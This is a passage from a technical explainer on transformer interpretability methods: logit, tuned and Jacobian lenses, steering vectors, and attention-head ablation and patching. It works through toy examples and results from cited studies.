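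A second test measured how similarly the lens and the model respond to a change in the vector. For example, both might give more probability to "dog". At each layer of Pythia 160M, the experimenters replaced the vector's components along the ten most influential directions with components from an unrelated text. The lens's output changed more like the model's at later layers, and at every layer the tuned lens matched the model's changes somewhat more closely than the logit lens did.

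Both tests support the claim that the tuned lens relies on directions the model uses. But because they average over ordinary text, they don't establish that a particular word decoded at a given layer contributed to a particular answer.

### The cost of predicting the final answer

The KL objective trains the lens at every layer to match the model's final output, which can hide the intermediate steps. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and at some middle layer its hidden vector encodes Texas but not yet Austin. If vectors like this one are usually followed by "Austin" in training, a lens that maps them straight to "Austin" gets a lower loss than one that shows "Texas". The heatmap would then show the answer several layers too early and leave out the intermediate step.

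Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that required unstated intermediate steps. They found it less useful for inspecting internal computation than either the logit lens or their own alternative. So anticipating the output gives the tuned lens its low perplexity but makes it less useful for finding where a computation went wrong.

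The same caution applies to the corrected lenses that Lombardo and colleagues trained, since these used the same objective. When such a lens recovers the model's eventual prediction in 20% of cases after one layer, it probably succeeds partly because the map has learned which words tend to follow which. In those cases the vector held enough information for a linear map to produce the prediction, but the model itself may not have computed it yet.

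### The Jacobian lens

The alternative from Gurnee and colleagues is the Jacobian lens, which measures its correction instead of training it to match a target. For each layer l, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream vector at layer l and position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each entry of that vector would change each entry of the final vector, both at position t and at every later position t'. The resulting grid of slopes is called a Jacobian matrix.
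3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and about 1,000 prompts, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. The average is J_l.
4. To decode a new vector, multiply it by J_l, then apply the model's own final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax.

In symbols:

J_l = average of (d h_final,t' / d h_l,t) over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l · h_l))

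If J_l is the identity matrix, this lens is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in a model's last several layers, where little computation remains to change the directions.

The average includes later positions because attention heads carry information forward. A vector at the word "Dallas" can affect what the model writes several words later, even if it has no effect on the word right after "Dallas". The logit lens measures only how the vector lines up with the next token.

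#### Why the average matters

The slopes from a single prompt combine a general disposition to say a word with how the model is using that word in the prompt. For example, strengthening a vector that represents "soccer" raises the logit of "soccer" in a prompt that asks for the name of a sport, but raises the logit of "eleven" in a prompt that asks how many players are on a team. Averaging the slopes over a thousand varied prompts mostly cancels the effects specific to each prompt and keeps the vector's recurring tendency to make the model say "soccer" when a sport is called for.

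Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions behave like dispositions. They told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the Jacobian lens direction for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message. The model said "lightning" only when its reply reached the point of naming the thought. A high Jacobian lens score for a word at a given position therefore does not mean that the word comes next.

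In another test, the experimenters asked the same model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" inside "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers "edly", the next piece of the word. The intermediate value appeared before the result, though the model wrote neither. Researchers have therefore also tried the lens in safety audits, to look for considerations that a model leaves out of its answer.

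#### Comparison with the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who invented a rival lens, found the logit lens quite useful in practice. They found that it can capture much of the same structure as their own lens, though somewhat less reliably, particularly in earlier layers.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) independently compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model, using 25 questions like the one about Dallas, all of which the model answered correctly. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens ranked the right state among its top five words from layer 7 (the median), while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Neither lens ranked a wrong state in its top five there. But the Jacobian lens was ahead by at most a layer or two on a different task, which looked for final answers that were already readable before the model wrote out its reasoning.

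They then tested whether the model used the state. At layer 21, they removed the part of the vector at "Dallas" along the Jacobian lens direction for "Texas" and added a larger amount along the direction for "California". These swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The state was also readable at the last token of the prompt, from layer 23 with the Jacobian lens and layer 25 with the logit lens, but swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs.

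The logit lens and the Jacobian lens use very different directions for the same word at layer 8, where their average cosine similarity was 0.06 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means identical). By layer 33 it was 0.79. Adding the logit lens direction at the last token made a chosen word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards. The Jacobian lens direction did so only from layers 22 to 30 onwards, but it was far better for changing a fact that later tokens would draw on. These results come from one small model, but they show the logit lens working for edits that set the next word, so Barez and colleagues' claim that it is largely without use for interventions seems too strong, at least for that purpose.

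#### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so a concept without a single-token name shows up in pieces or not at all. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The output is also an unordered set of words, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has related them.

Here too, readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Barez and colleagues put the informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of its depth. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that a single averaged matrix cannot translate across so many layers. Gurnee and colleagues also could not make sense of some readings from the middle of the network.

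A Jacobian is also a linear approximation that describes the effect of tiny changes, yet the lens applies it to the whole vector. If a later component responds only when its input exceeds 4, its slope at an input of 3 is zero. It therefore contributes nothing to the Jacobian there, although raising the input to 6 would switch it on.

Averaging makes the Jacobian lens less reliable for words with several meanings. On antonym and translation prompts, Zahedi and colleagues found that the lens at layer 4 ranked a word only about 200th at that word's own position. Countries ranked first or second at their own positions from layer 1. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse ("flat" has 24 senses, "decorative" has one). This is probably because a name affects the output in much the same way in every context, whereas an ambiguous word has a consistent effect only once the context has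 settled its meaning.

### Information that no vocabulary lens shows

Adding a third number to the residual stream in the two-element example shows how all of these lenses can miss a cause. The unembedding rows are now (1, 0, 0) for Helium and (0, 1, 0) for Hydrogen, so neither uses the third number. After layer 1 the stream is (2, 0, 3). The 2 favours Helium, and the 3 records that the user prefers option (B). Layer 2 then adds the third number to the entry for whichever element is labelled (B). If (B) is hydrogen, the final vector is (2, 3, 3), and the model wrongly answers Hydrogen.

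The logit lens after layer 1 shows Helium ahead by 2, and it would show the same with any third number. What the Jacobian lens shows depends on the prompts behind its average. If (B) was hydrogen in all of them, raising the third number by 1 always raised the Hydrogen entry by 1, and the lens gives the right forecast. If (B) was hydrogen in half and helium in the other half, the average slope is 0.5 for each element, and the effect on the logit difference disappears. Leaving out normalisation, the readings are:

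| Reading | Vector decoded | Helium logit minus Hydrogen logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layer 1 | (2, 0, 3) | 2 |
| Jacobian lens after layer 1, (B) always hydrogen | (2, 3, 3) | −1 |
| Jacobian lens after layer 1, (B) hydrogen in half the prompts | (3.5, 1.5, 3) | 2 |
| Actual output when (B) is hydrogen | (2, 3, 3) | −1 |

A tuned lens would do no better in the mixed case. The vector after layer 1 is the same whichever element has the label, so no fixed map applied to it can give the right answer for both. A model could plausibly represent a user's stated opinion in this form.

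Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for directions that affect behaviour but aren't readable. The study used function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. To build each one, Nadaf averaged the residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples of the task, then subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream as the model processes a new prompt without examples often makes it perform the task.

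Nadaf tried 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which makes 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and strength. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was among the top ten in more than 10% of examples without steering. Both succeeded in 58 combinations and neither in one. Steering alone succeeded in 10, and the lens alone in 3. In the most striking case, adding the capitals vector at layer 4 of the base Llama model gave 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. (Elsewhere the study gives 67% for steering on this task and model, which is still far above the lens.)

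The vectors also decoded to nonsense. Even on tasks where steering accuracy exceeded 90%, almost none of the top 50 tokens was a correct answer to anything in the task. This makes sense if the vector works as an instruction such as "name the capital" and the prompt supplies the country.

The gap between steering and decoding is smaller than these figures suggest. The 5.6% comes from layer 32, the model's last layer, where the logit lens reproduces the actual prediction. The capital was therefore rarely among the top ten next tokens without steering, so low readings in earlier layers are expected. Steering also counted as a success if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens had to show it as the next token.

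Readings from the steered runs are more relevant, and they differ between models. For capitals in the base Llama model, the lens still reached at most 7.8% with steering. For the colours of objects in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the correct answer went from 1.2% readable without steering to 91.8% with it.

Nadaf also trained a correction for each layer to check whether drift could explain the unreadable cases. With the correction applied, 13 of 14 cases were still unreadable (this check counted 14 cases, not 10). The correction was trained to match the final vector rather than the final distribution, and it could only rescale and shift each vector entry separately. It therefore couldn't undo a rotation, as a full tuned lens can, so the check doesn't rule out drift.

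A more flexible decoder, a small neural network trained on the activations, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 original cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the logit lens had the right letter among its top ten 8.1% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the network and 34.6% for a control network trained on shuffled answers. Three of the other five cases concern colours, and so few colours are possible that the control scored as high as the real network. The test therefore cannot show whether the information was there in those three cases, although Nadaf describes all five as invisible to every decoder tried. There is stronger evidence that, in several cases, the activations held an answer that the logit lens missed.

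Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a transformer whose units each respond to a definite, nameable condition. In the middle layers, the units' output was unreadable through the raw unembedding matrix, but a tuned lens made part of it readable. Most of the MLP units were selective detectors, yet only about half produced output that decoded to a category of words. The abstract concepts became decodable only in the final layers. The proportions may differ in an ordinary transformer, but there is no obvious reason why everything it computes should correspond to a word in its vocabulary.

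### What an unreadable layer implies

If a lens doesn't show an answer at some layer, the vector there has only a small component along that lens's direction for the answer's token, but it may still contain the information. Zahedi and colleagues demonstrated this with the antonym and translation prompts. They copied the whole vector at one word's position from a prompt containing a different word, and the model gave the answer for the new word 80% to 88% of the time. Yet at layer 12, the new word ranked only about 1,100th (antonyms) or 2,100th (translation) among the words whose Jacobian lens scores rose after the copying.

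The relevant information therefore arrived at or before the first layer where the answer becomes readable. The same applies to the critical layer of a contrast pair. If two curves separate at layer 22, the cause may be at layer 22, or it may be at layer 10 and a later layer converted it into a readable form. A failed reading with a second lens makes simple drift less likely, but the two runs could still differ before that point. Comparing the vectors from the two prompts directly would show whether they differ, but not whether the difference matters.

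Edits built from the lens's own directions will probably fail at an unreadable layer. On the antonym and translation prompts, swapping one word's direction for another's worked in at most 7% of cases with either lens.

The last layer is an exception, because a low logit lens score for the answer at the final position there means the model is unlikely to give it next.

A search for the heads behind a failure therefore has to include layers where the lens shows nothing. In the extended example, suppose a single head in layer 1 wrote (0, 0, 3). Direct logit attribution assigns that head zero contribution to the logit difference, but removing the head changes the final difference from −1 to 2 and restores the correct answer.

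## How attention heads are ablated

To ablate an attention head, an experimenter reruns the model on the same prompt, replaces the head's output with an uninformative value, and lets every later component recompute from the altered residual stream. The resulting change in the model's answer is the head's effect, including the indirect effects through later components that direct logit attribution leaves out.

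A full study has six steps:

1. Fix the behaviour and its metric. For the helium question, the behaviour is switching to (B) after the user's opinion, and the metric is the logit difference Δ, with accuracy as a check.
2. Split the prompts into a discovery set and a held-out set. Rank the heads on the discovery set, for example by ablating each one in turn, and select the top few.
3. Replace the outputs of the selected heads, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.
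4. Measure the metric on the held-out prompts. Some heads reach the top of a ranking partly by luck, so their effect on the discovery set is likely to be too high.
5. Ablate matched controls, meaning equally many other heads, often from the same layers, and compare the effects.
6. Test abilities that the heads should not affect, such as general knowledge or fluency.

Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time takes one extra run over the prompts per head, or 144 runs for GPT-2 Small and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B.

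### Origins in head pruning

The method comes from work on making models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask that was normally 1, then set the mask to 0 for one head at a time. In one of their models, which translated English into French, the encoder (the half that reads the English sentence) had 96 heads. Only 8 of them made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it.

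Most, but not all, layers also worked with a single head. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the last layer of attention from the French decoder to the English encoder, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

They then removed heads from the whole model, starting with those that a gradient-based estimate rated least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and about 40% from BERT, an early Google language model, before performance fell sharply. It fell even though most heads could be removed individually with little effect.

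In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed heads during training by giving each encoder head a gate and penalising open gates. On English–Russian translation, 38 of 48 gates closed and BLEU fell by 0.15. However, the rest of the encoder kept training as the gates closed, so the remaining heads could have learned functions of the removed ones. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a retrained encoder needs rather than what each head did in the original model, and a search for the cause of a failure has to keep the parameters fixed to avoid this problem.

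The last heads to go were mostly ones with a recognisable job, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object. (Kadem and Zheng write that heads attending to neighbouring words were among the least important in this study, but Voita and colleagues report the opposite.)

### What to put in the head's place

A head's output a on a prompt x is the sum of its average over some reference set of prompts, μ, and a deviation specific to that prompt, δ:

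a(x) = μ + δ(x)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare the two most common methods. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only δ.

In the two-element example, head A writes (2, 0), head B writes (0, 3), and Hydrogen wins by 1. Zeroing B leaves (2, 0), so Helium wins by 2. If B's average output over the reference set is (0, 1), mean ablation leaves (2, 1), and Helium wins by only 1. The two results differ because mean ablation keeps the 1 that B adds to the Hydrogen logit on an average prompt. Mean ablation therefore removes only the part of B's output that depends on this prompt, whereas zeroing removes all of it.

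When a user's opinion triggers the failure, mean ablation usually comes closer to testing what the experimenter wants to know, but its result depends on the reference set. If every reference prompt contained an opinion in favour of Hydrogen, head B's average output might be (0, 3), and mean ablation would change nothing.

Two other methods also use a reference set. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from a randomly drawn prompt. Optimal ablation inserts the single constant vector that least disturbs the model's predictions across the whole set. To compare all four, suppose that the reference set has three prompts, that B writes (0, 3) on one of them and (0, 0) on the other two, and that A always writes (2, 0). Without normalisation, the results are:

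| Method | Replacement for B's output | What it removes | Baseline it assumes | Δ (Helium minus Hydrogen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | Nothing | None | −1 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | The whole output | An output of zero is neutral | 2 |
| Mean | (0, 1) | The deviation from the average | The average output is neutral | 1 |
| Resample | (0, 3) or (0, 0) | The link between output and prompt | Any output from the set is a fair substitute | −1 in a third of draws, 2 in the rest |
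| Optimal | About (0, 1.26) | The variation between prompts | The least disruptive constant is neutral | 0.74 |

Resampling gives the same average Δ as mean ablation, but the model still answers Hydrogen in a third of the draws. Accuracy and average logit difference can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same head.

The choice of replacement value matters because replacing an output can worsen a model's performance in two ways, as Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Later components may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation replaces the output with a constant that keeps spoofing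 to the minimum possible for any constant.

One comparison of the methods used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives the smallest effect by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the effect of zero ablation on a typical component was disruption caused by the inserted zeros.

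The gap between zero and mean ablation can be much smaller for very important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. Both kinds of ablation lowered performance on a check of general abilities by only 1.0%, and removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%.

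Optimal ablation can also hide a head's role in a failure, because its constant preserves the model's existing predictions, including the wrong ones. If the reference set contains only failures in which B always writes (0, 3), the best constant is (0, 3), and the head again appears to have no effect. The set should therefore include prompts that the model gets right. The method also takes more compute, because each component needs its own trained vector. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

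Zero ablation remains common because it is simple and needs no reference set. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely.

### Blocking attention links

An experimenter can also leave the head in place and change where it attends. Attention Knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023, blocks chosen attention links, such as the one from the last position to the user's "(B)". Setting a link's score to minus infinity before the head's softmax gives it a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. The assumed baseline is therefore the same head with its attention redistributed among the remaining positions, so it may read more from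 them. The head can no longer read directly from "(B)" at the last position, but information from "(B)" can still arrive there through other positions that attended to it in earlier layers.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, called Attention Sink, which lets a position attend only to itself and to the first token, a start-of-text marker with no content of its own. The head then can't bring in anything from the rest of the prompt, although it still writes a vector based on those two positions. The baseline is an idle head, because earlier research found that heads tend to attend to the first token when they aren't doing anything specific. To check how far this changes normal behaviour, Zhou and colleagues measured attention in six models of around seven billion parameters and found that the last position already gave between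 64% and 80% of its attention to these two tokens.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) ablates heads by spreading each head's attention evenly over the tokens. This removes the head's selectivity, but the head still outputs an average of the information from the tokens it can attend to. Replacing each head's attention with its average attention pattern led to the same conclusions in the study's 180 small transformers.

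### How activation patching differs

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a second run, which the experimenter chooses to create a particular contrast. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter saves a component's output on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into the Colosseum run, and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, whereas zeroing the component would disturb everything it contributes, including information about the language or the grammar.

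The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. For the helium error, an experimenter can insert a head's output from the correct run into the failing run to test whether that head alone can restore the answer. The reverse patch tests whether the head's normal output is needed to keep the answer correct. If either of two heads is enough for the correct answer, restoring one fixes the failing run, but corrupting one has no effect. Corrupting one does break the answer when both heads are needed, but restoring only one then isn't enough to fix it.

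Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching and ablation in an idealised model where components' contributions to the score add up. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions in the two runs, while ablating it changes the score by its whole contribution in the run under study. The size of one change therefore does not limit the size of the other.

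Khemais's example fits the helium question. Suppose two heads each contribute −0.5 to Δ in the failing run and +1 in the correct run, and nothing else contributes. Δ is then −1 in the failing run and 2 in the correct one. Zeroing either head in the failing run raises Δ to −0.5, so the model still answers Hydrogen. Patching either head from the correct run raises Δ to 0.5, and the model answers Helium. Ablation alone would make both heads look unimportant. Conversely, zeroing a head that contributes −3 in both runs raises Δ by 3, but patching it leaves Δ unchanged because its contribution doesn't depend on the opinion.

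Ablation and patching are most useful together. A drop in performance after ablation may only reflect disruption to the model, while patching a head can change the answer even when other components would have preserved it after ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore applies both methods to the same sets of heads.

Passing several of these tests still doesn't establish what a head does. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), ablating one head damaged a Qwen model's answers to time-arithmetic questions, and restoring the head's original activation repaired most of the damage. If the head encoded which calculation to perform, moving its activation to a different prompt should have made the model perform that calculation there. The score of the transferred answer rose, but it rose more in a control that used an activation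 from a prompt with the same calculation as the target. The transfer therefore gave no evidence that the head carried the calculation.

### One head at a time, or many

Single-head ablation gives every head a score but can miss heads that duplicate each other's function. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing head, also hides effects. Cumulative ablation removes the top-ranked head, then the top two, and so on, and plots performance against the number removed. The curve shows whether a few heads account for most of an effect or the effect builds up gradually. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses cumulative ablation at seven levels between 1% and 20% of all heads.

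A cumulative ranking is fixed in advance, so it doesn't account for how heads interact. Greedy ablation removes the head with the largest effect, then retests all the remaining heads before choosing the next one. Choosing five of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads this way takes 710 tests, whereas testing every possible set of five would take about 481 million. The greedy method can still miss a pair of heads if removing either one alone has no effect.

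Zhou and colleagues' study of negation shows how much the choice of which heads to ablate can matter. They gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and counted an answer as correct if, for example, "dog" scored higher than "frog". Llama-3.1-8B answered 50.5% of the prompts correctly. They then applied Attention Sink at the last position to all the heads from a chosen layer to the end of the model. With the best starting layer, accuracy rose to 67.8%. This figure is probably somewhat high, because they chose the layer using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement.

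Restricting a narrow window of layers instead reduced accuracy sharply around layer 14, improved it around layer 17, and hardly changed it in much later layers. Attention around layer 14 therefore helps the model process "not", while attention around layer 17 pushes it towards the wrong answer. A cumulative ablation starting before layer 14 would have mixed the two effects. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut attention heads", but these experiments restricted all the heads in a layer together, so they identify layers rather than individual heads.

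### Matched controls

Removing any 50 heads from a model is likely to do some damage, so the effect of removing a selected set means little without a comparison. The simplest control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses this control for every number of heads up to half the model's total, with five random draws each time, and excludes the selected heads from the draws.

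Randomly chosen control heads may come from different layers than the selected heads, and the damage from removing a head varies by layer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares its cumulative ablations with five random orderings that match the number of heads but not their layers. If the selected heads are mostly in the first layers, removing them could have a larger effect than removing the control heads only because of where they are. *Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids this problem by drawing the same number of control heads from each layer.

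Layer matching becomes difficult when the selection is large. One *Thought Anchors* condition removed 512 heads, including more than half the heads in some layers. The control for those layers used the lowest-scoring heads instead. If the selection took the top 60% of a layer, the control took the bottom 60%, so the two sets shared 20% of the layer's heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the selection in Pythia-2.8B covered 443 of 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in 17 layers. Its layer-matched control shared 222 heads with it, and ablating that control destroyed 90.5% of the performance gain under study. A control that overlaps this much can't show whether the selected heads matter more than others in the same layers.

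The number of random draws also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. If ablating the selected heads has a larger effect than ablating any of five randomly drawn sets, the p-value is still 1 in 6, or about 0.17, because the selected set would rank first among six that often by chance. With a thousand draws, the p-value can be as low as about 0.001.

### Huang's audit of GPT-2 Small

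Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied most of these checks to GPT-2 Small, starting with whether the code removed a head at all. In the main task, copying, each prompt listed four unrelated words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to select heads and another 100 to test them. Huang also used a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, to check whether the heads mattered specifically for copying.

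#### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In each layer, a matrix called the output projection combines the results of the attention heads. Its input is a single vector containing the heads' results side by side, which in GPT-2 Small means 12 slices of 64 numbers. Each number in its output, which is added to the residual stream, can depend on every head. To remove one head, the code therefore has to zero that head's slice before the projection. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of 64 numbers after the projection, when the heads were already mixed.

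Suppose heads A and B were in the same layer and wrote (2, 1) and (0, 3), so that the layer's update was (2, 4). Removing B should leave A's output, (2, 1). Zeroing the second number of the update also deletes the 1 that A wrote, leaving (2, 0). If B had also written to the first number, zeroing only the second would have left that part of B's output in place.

Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty method correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code runs without errors and changes the model's output. Huang's released code includes tests that catch it by checking that the ablation zeroes exactly one slice of the projection's input and leaves the rest unchanged. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* and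 *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* both intervene at the correct place.

#### Accuracy at the floor and the ceiling

GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the addition prompts. Ablating a head can't lower its accuracy on addition any further, so accuracy can't show damage there. On copying, accuracy can drop a lot, but it stays the same if the model becomes less confident in the correct word and still ranks it first.

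Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying and −7.44 on addition, and could rise or fall on both tasks. The same problem affects research on failures. A set of prompts chosen because the model gets them wrong starts at 0% accuracy, so an ablation that halves the wrong answer's lead leaves accuracy unchanged.

#### The effect on held-out prompts

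The five heads that Huang selected with the correct method were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the held-out prompts, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind produced as large an average drop as the selected heads (p = 0.001). The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

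This is good evidence that these heads affect copying more than others do. But the figure of 0.412 is an average over five separate single-head ablations, so it doesn't measure the effect of ablating all five at once. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may be spoofing.

#### Whether the heads are specific to copying

To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies that removing a head also worsened addition by about 0.27 nats, or two-thirds of its effect on copying. For random heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, and 7.8% of draws produced a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The difference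 shrank to 0.056 nats, and the p-value rose to 0.274.

So the audit did not establish that the five heads are specific to copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, where a head's output can affect almost everything that follows, so a general role is plausible. The heads may still have a special role in copying, though, and addition is a weak comparison. GPT-2 Small can't add, so a lower log-probability on addition shows that the model's predictions changed but not that it lost an ability. A task that the model performs moderately well would have been more informative.

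Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. The faulty and correct methods again gave almost unrelated results, with a correlation of 0.001 and no shared heads among the top five. The selected heads had an average effect of 0.586 nats on held-out copying prompts, compared with 0.080 for random heads. This time they also passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats between the two tasks, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001).

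## Why the effect of removing a head can mislead

Removing a head can have almost no effect even when the head is part of the cause of a failure, because later components may change their output to compensate. Removing a head can also change the answer sharply even though the head does nothing specific to the failure.

### Direct and total effects

In the two-element example, head A writes (2, 0), head B writes (0, 3), and Hydrogen wins by 1. Zeroing B lets Helium win by 2, a change of 3, if nothing later in the model depends on B. Suppose a third head, C, in layer 3 writes nothing while B is active but writes (0, 2) when B's output is missing. Zeroing B now leaves (2, 2), so the two elements tie, and the lead changes by 1 instead of 3.

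The direct effect of removing B is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute. Here the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct contribution

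They apply this to the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. For Δ in the example, self-repair is 1 − 3 = −2, which is C's contribution.

| Intervention | Final stream | Δ (Helium minus Hydrogen) | Change in Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | −1 | – |
| Zero B, hold C at its original output | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 |
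| Zero B, let C recompute | (2, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Zero C | (2, 3) | −1 | 0 |
| Zero B and C | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 |

Testing one head at a time would give B a small effect and C none, although removing both restores the correct answer.

Patching in the opposite direction can reveal B's full effect. Suppose that B and C both write nothing when the prompt contains no opinion. The experimenter takes B's output, (0, 3), from the failing run and inserts it into the correct run. Δ falls from 2 to −1, the full change of 3, because C writes nothing while B's output is present. This identifies B but not C, which is inactive in both runs.

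The total effect matters for a proposed repair, because C would also compensate in the repaired model. The direct effect is closer to an explanation of the original error, but it leaves out anything B does through other components.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads like C in GPT-2 Small. They studied the name task used in Li and Janson's comparison of ablation methods. If Mary and John go to the store and John then gives someone a drink, the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, as the recipient. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

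They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Its main route has three steps:

1. Several heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Four heads bring this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. They took each head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along paths to the model's output that passed through no other head. The outputs of MLPs could still change, so this measures slightly more than the direct effect defined above.

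Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, though it should have ruined the model's performance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with those heads removed, they found that other heads had begun to write the correct name. They labelled the eight with the most influence "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers, while two copied both names equally and two copied "John".

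In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the name movers raised the direct contribution of one backup, head 10.6, to the logit difference from 0.07 to 0.21, while a random comparison head's contribution stayed near zero. The study also looked for backups without removing any heads. Backup heads already attended mainly to the correct name in the intact model, and ranking heads by this attention alone placed a backup above a control head about 96% of the time. This method depends on the answer being a word in the prompt, so it would not help with an answer that the model has to recall.

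A more general check is joint ablation, which means removing the main heads first and then retesting the rest, but it is hard to know when to stop. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, gave similar results in both. But a greedy search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. So although the circuit includes the known backup heads, it leaves out components that matter when enough others are missing.

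A circuit can closely match the intact model and still omit the backup heads. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the model's original logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46, but matched the model much less closely when heads were removed.

### How common self-repair is

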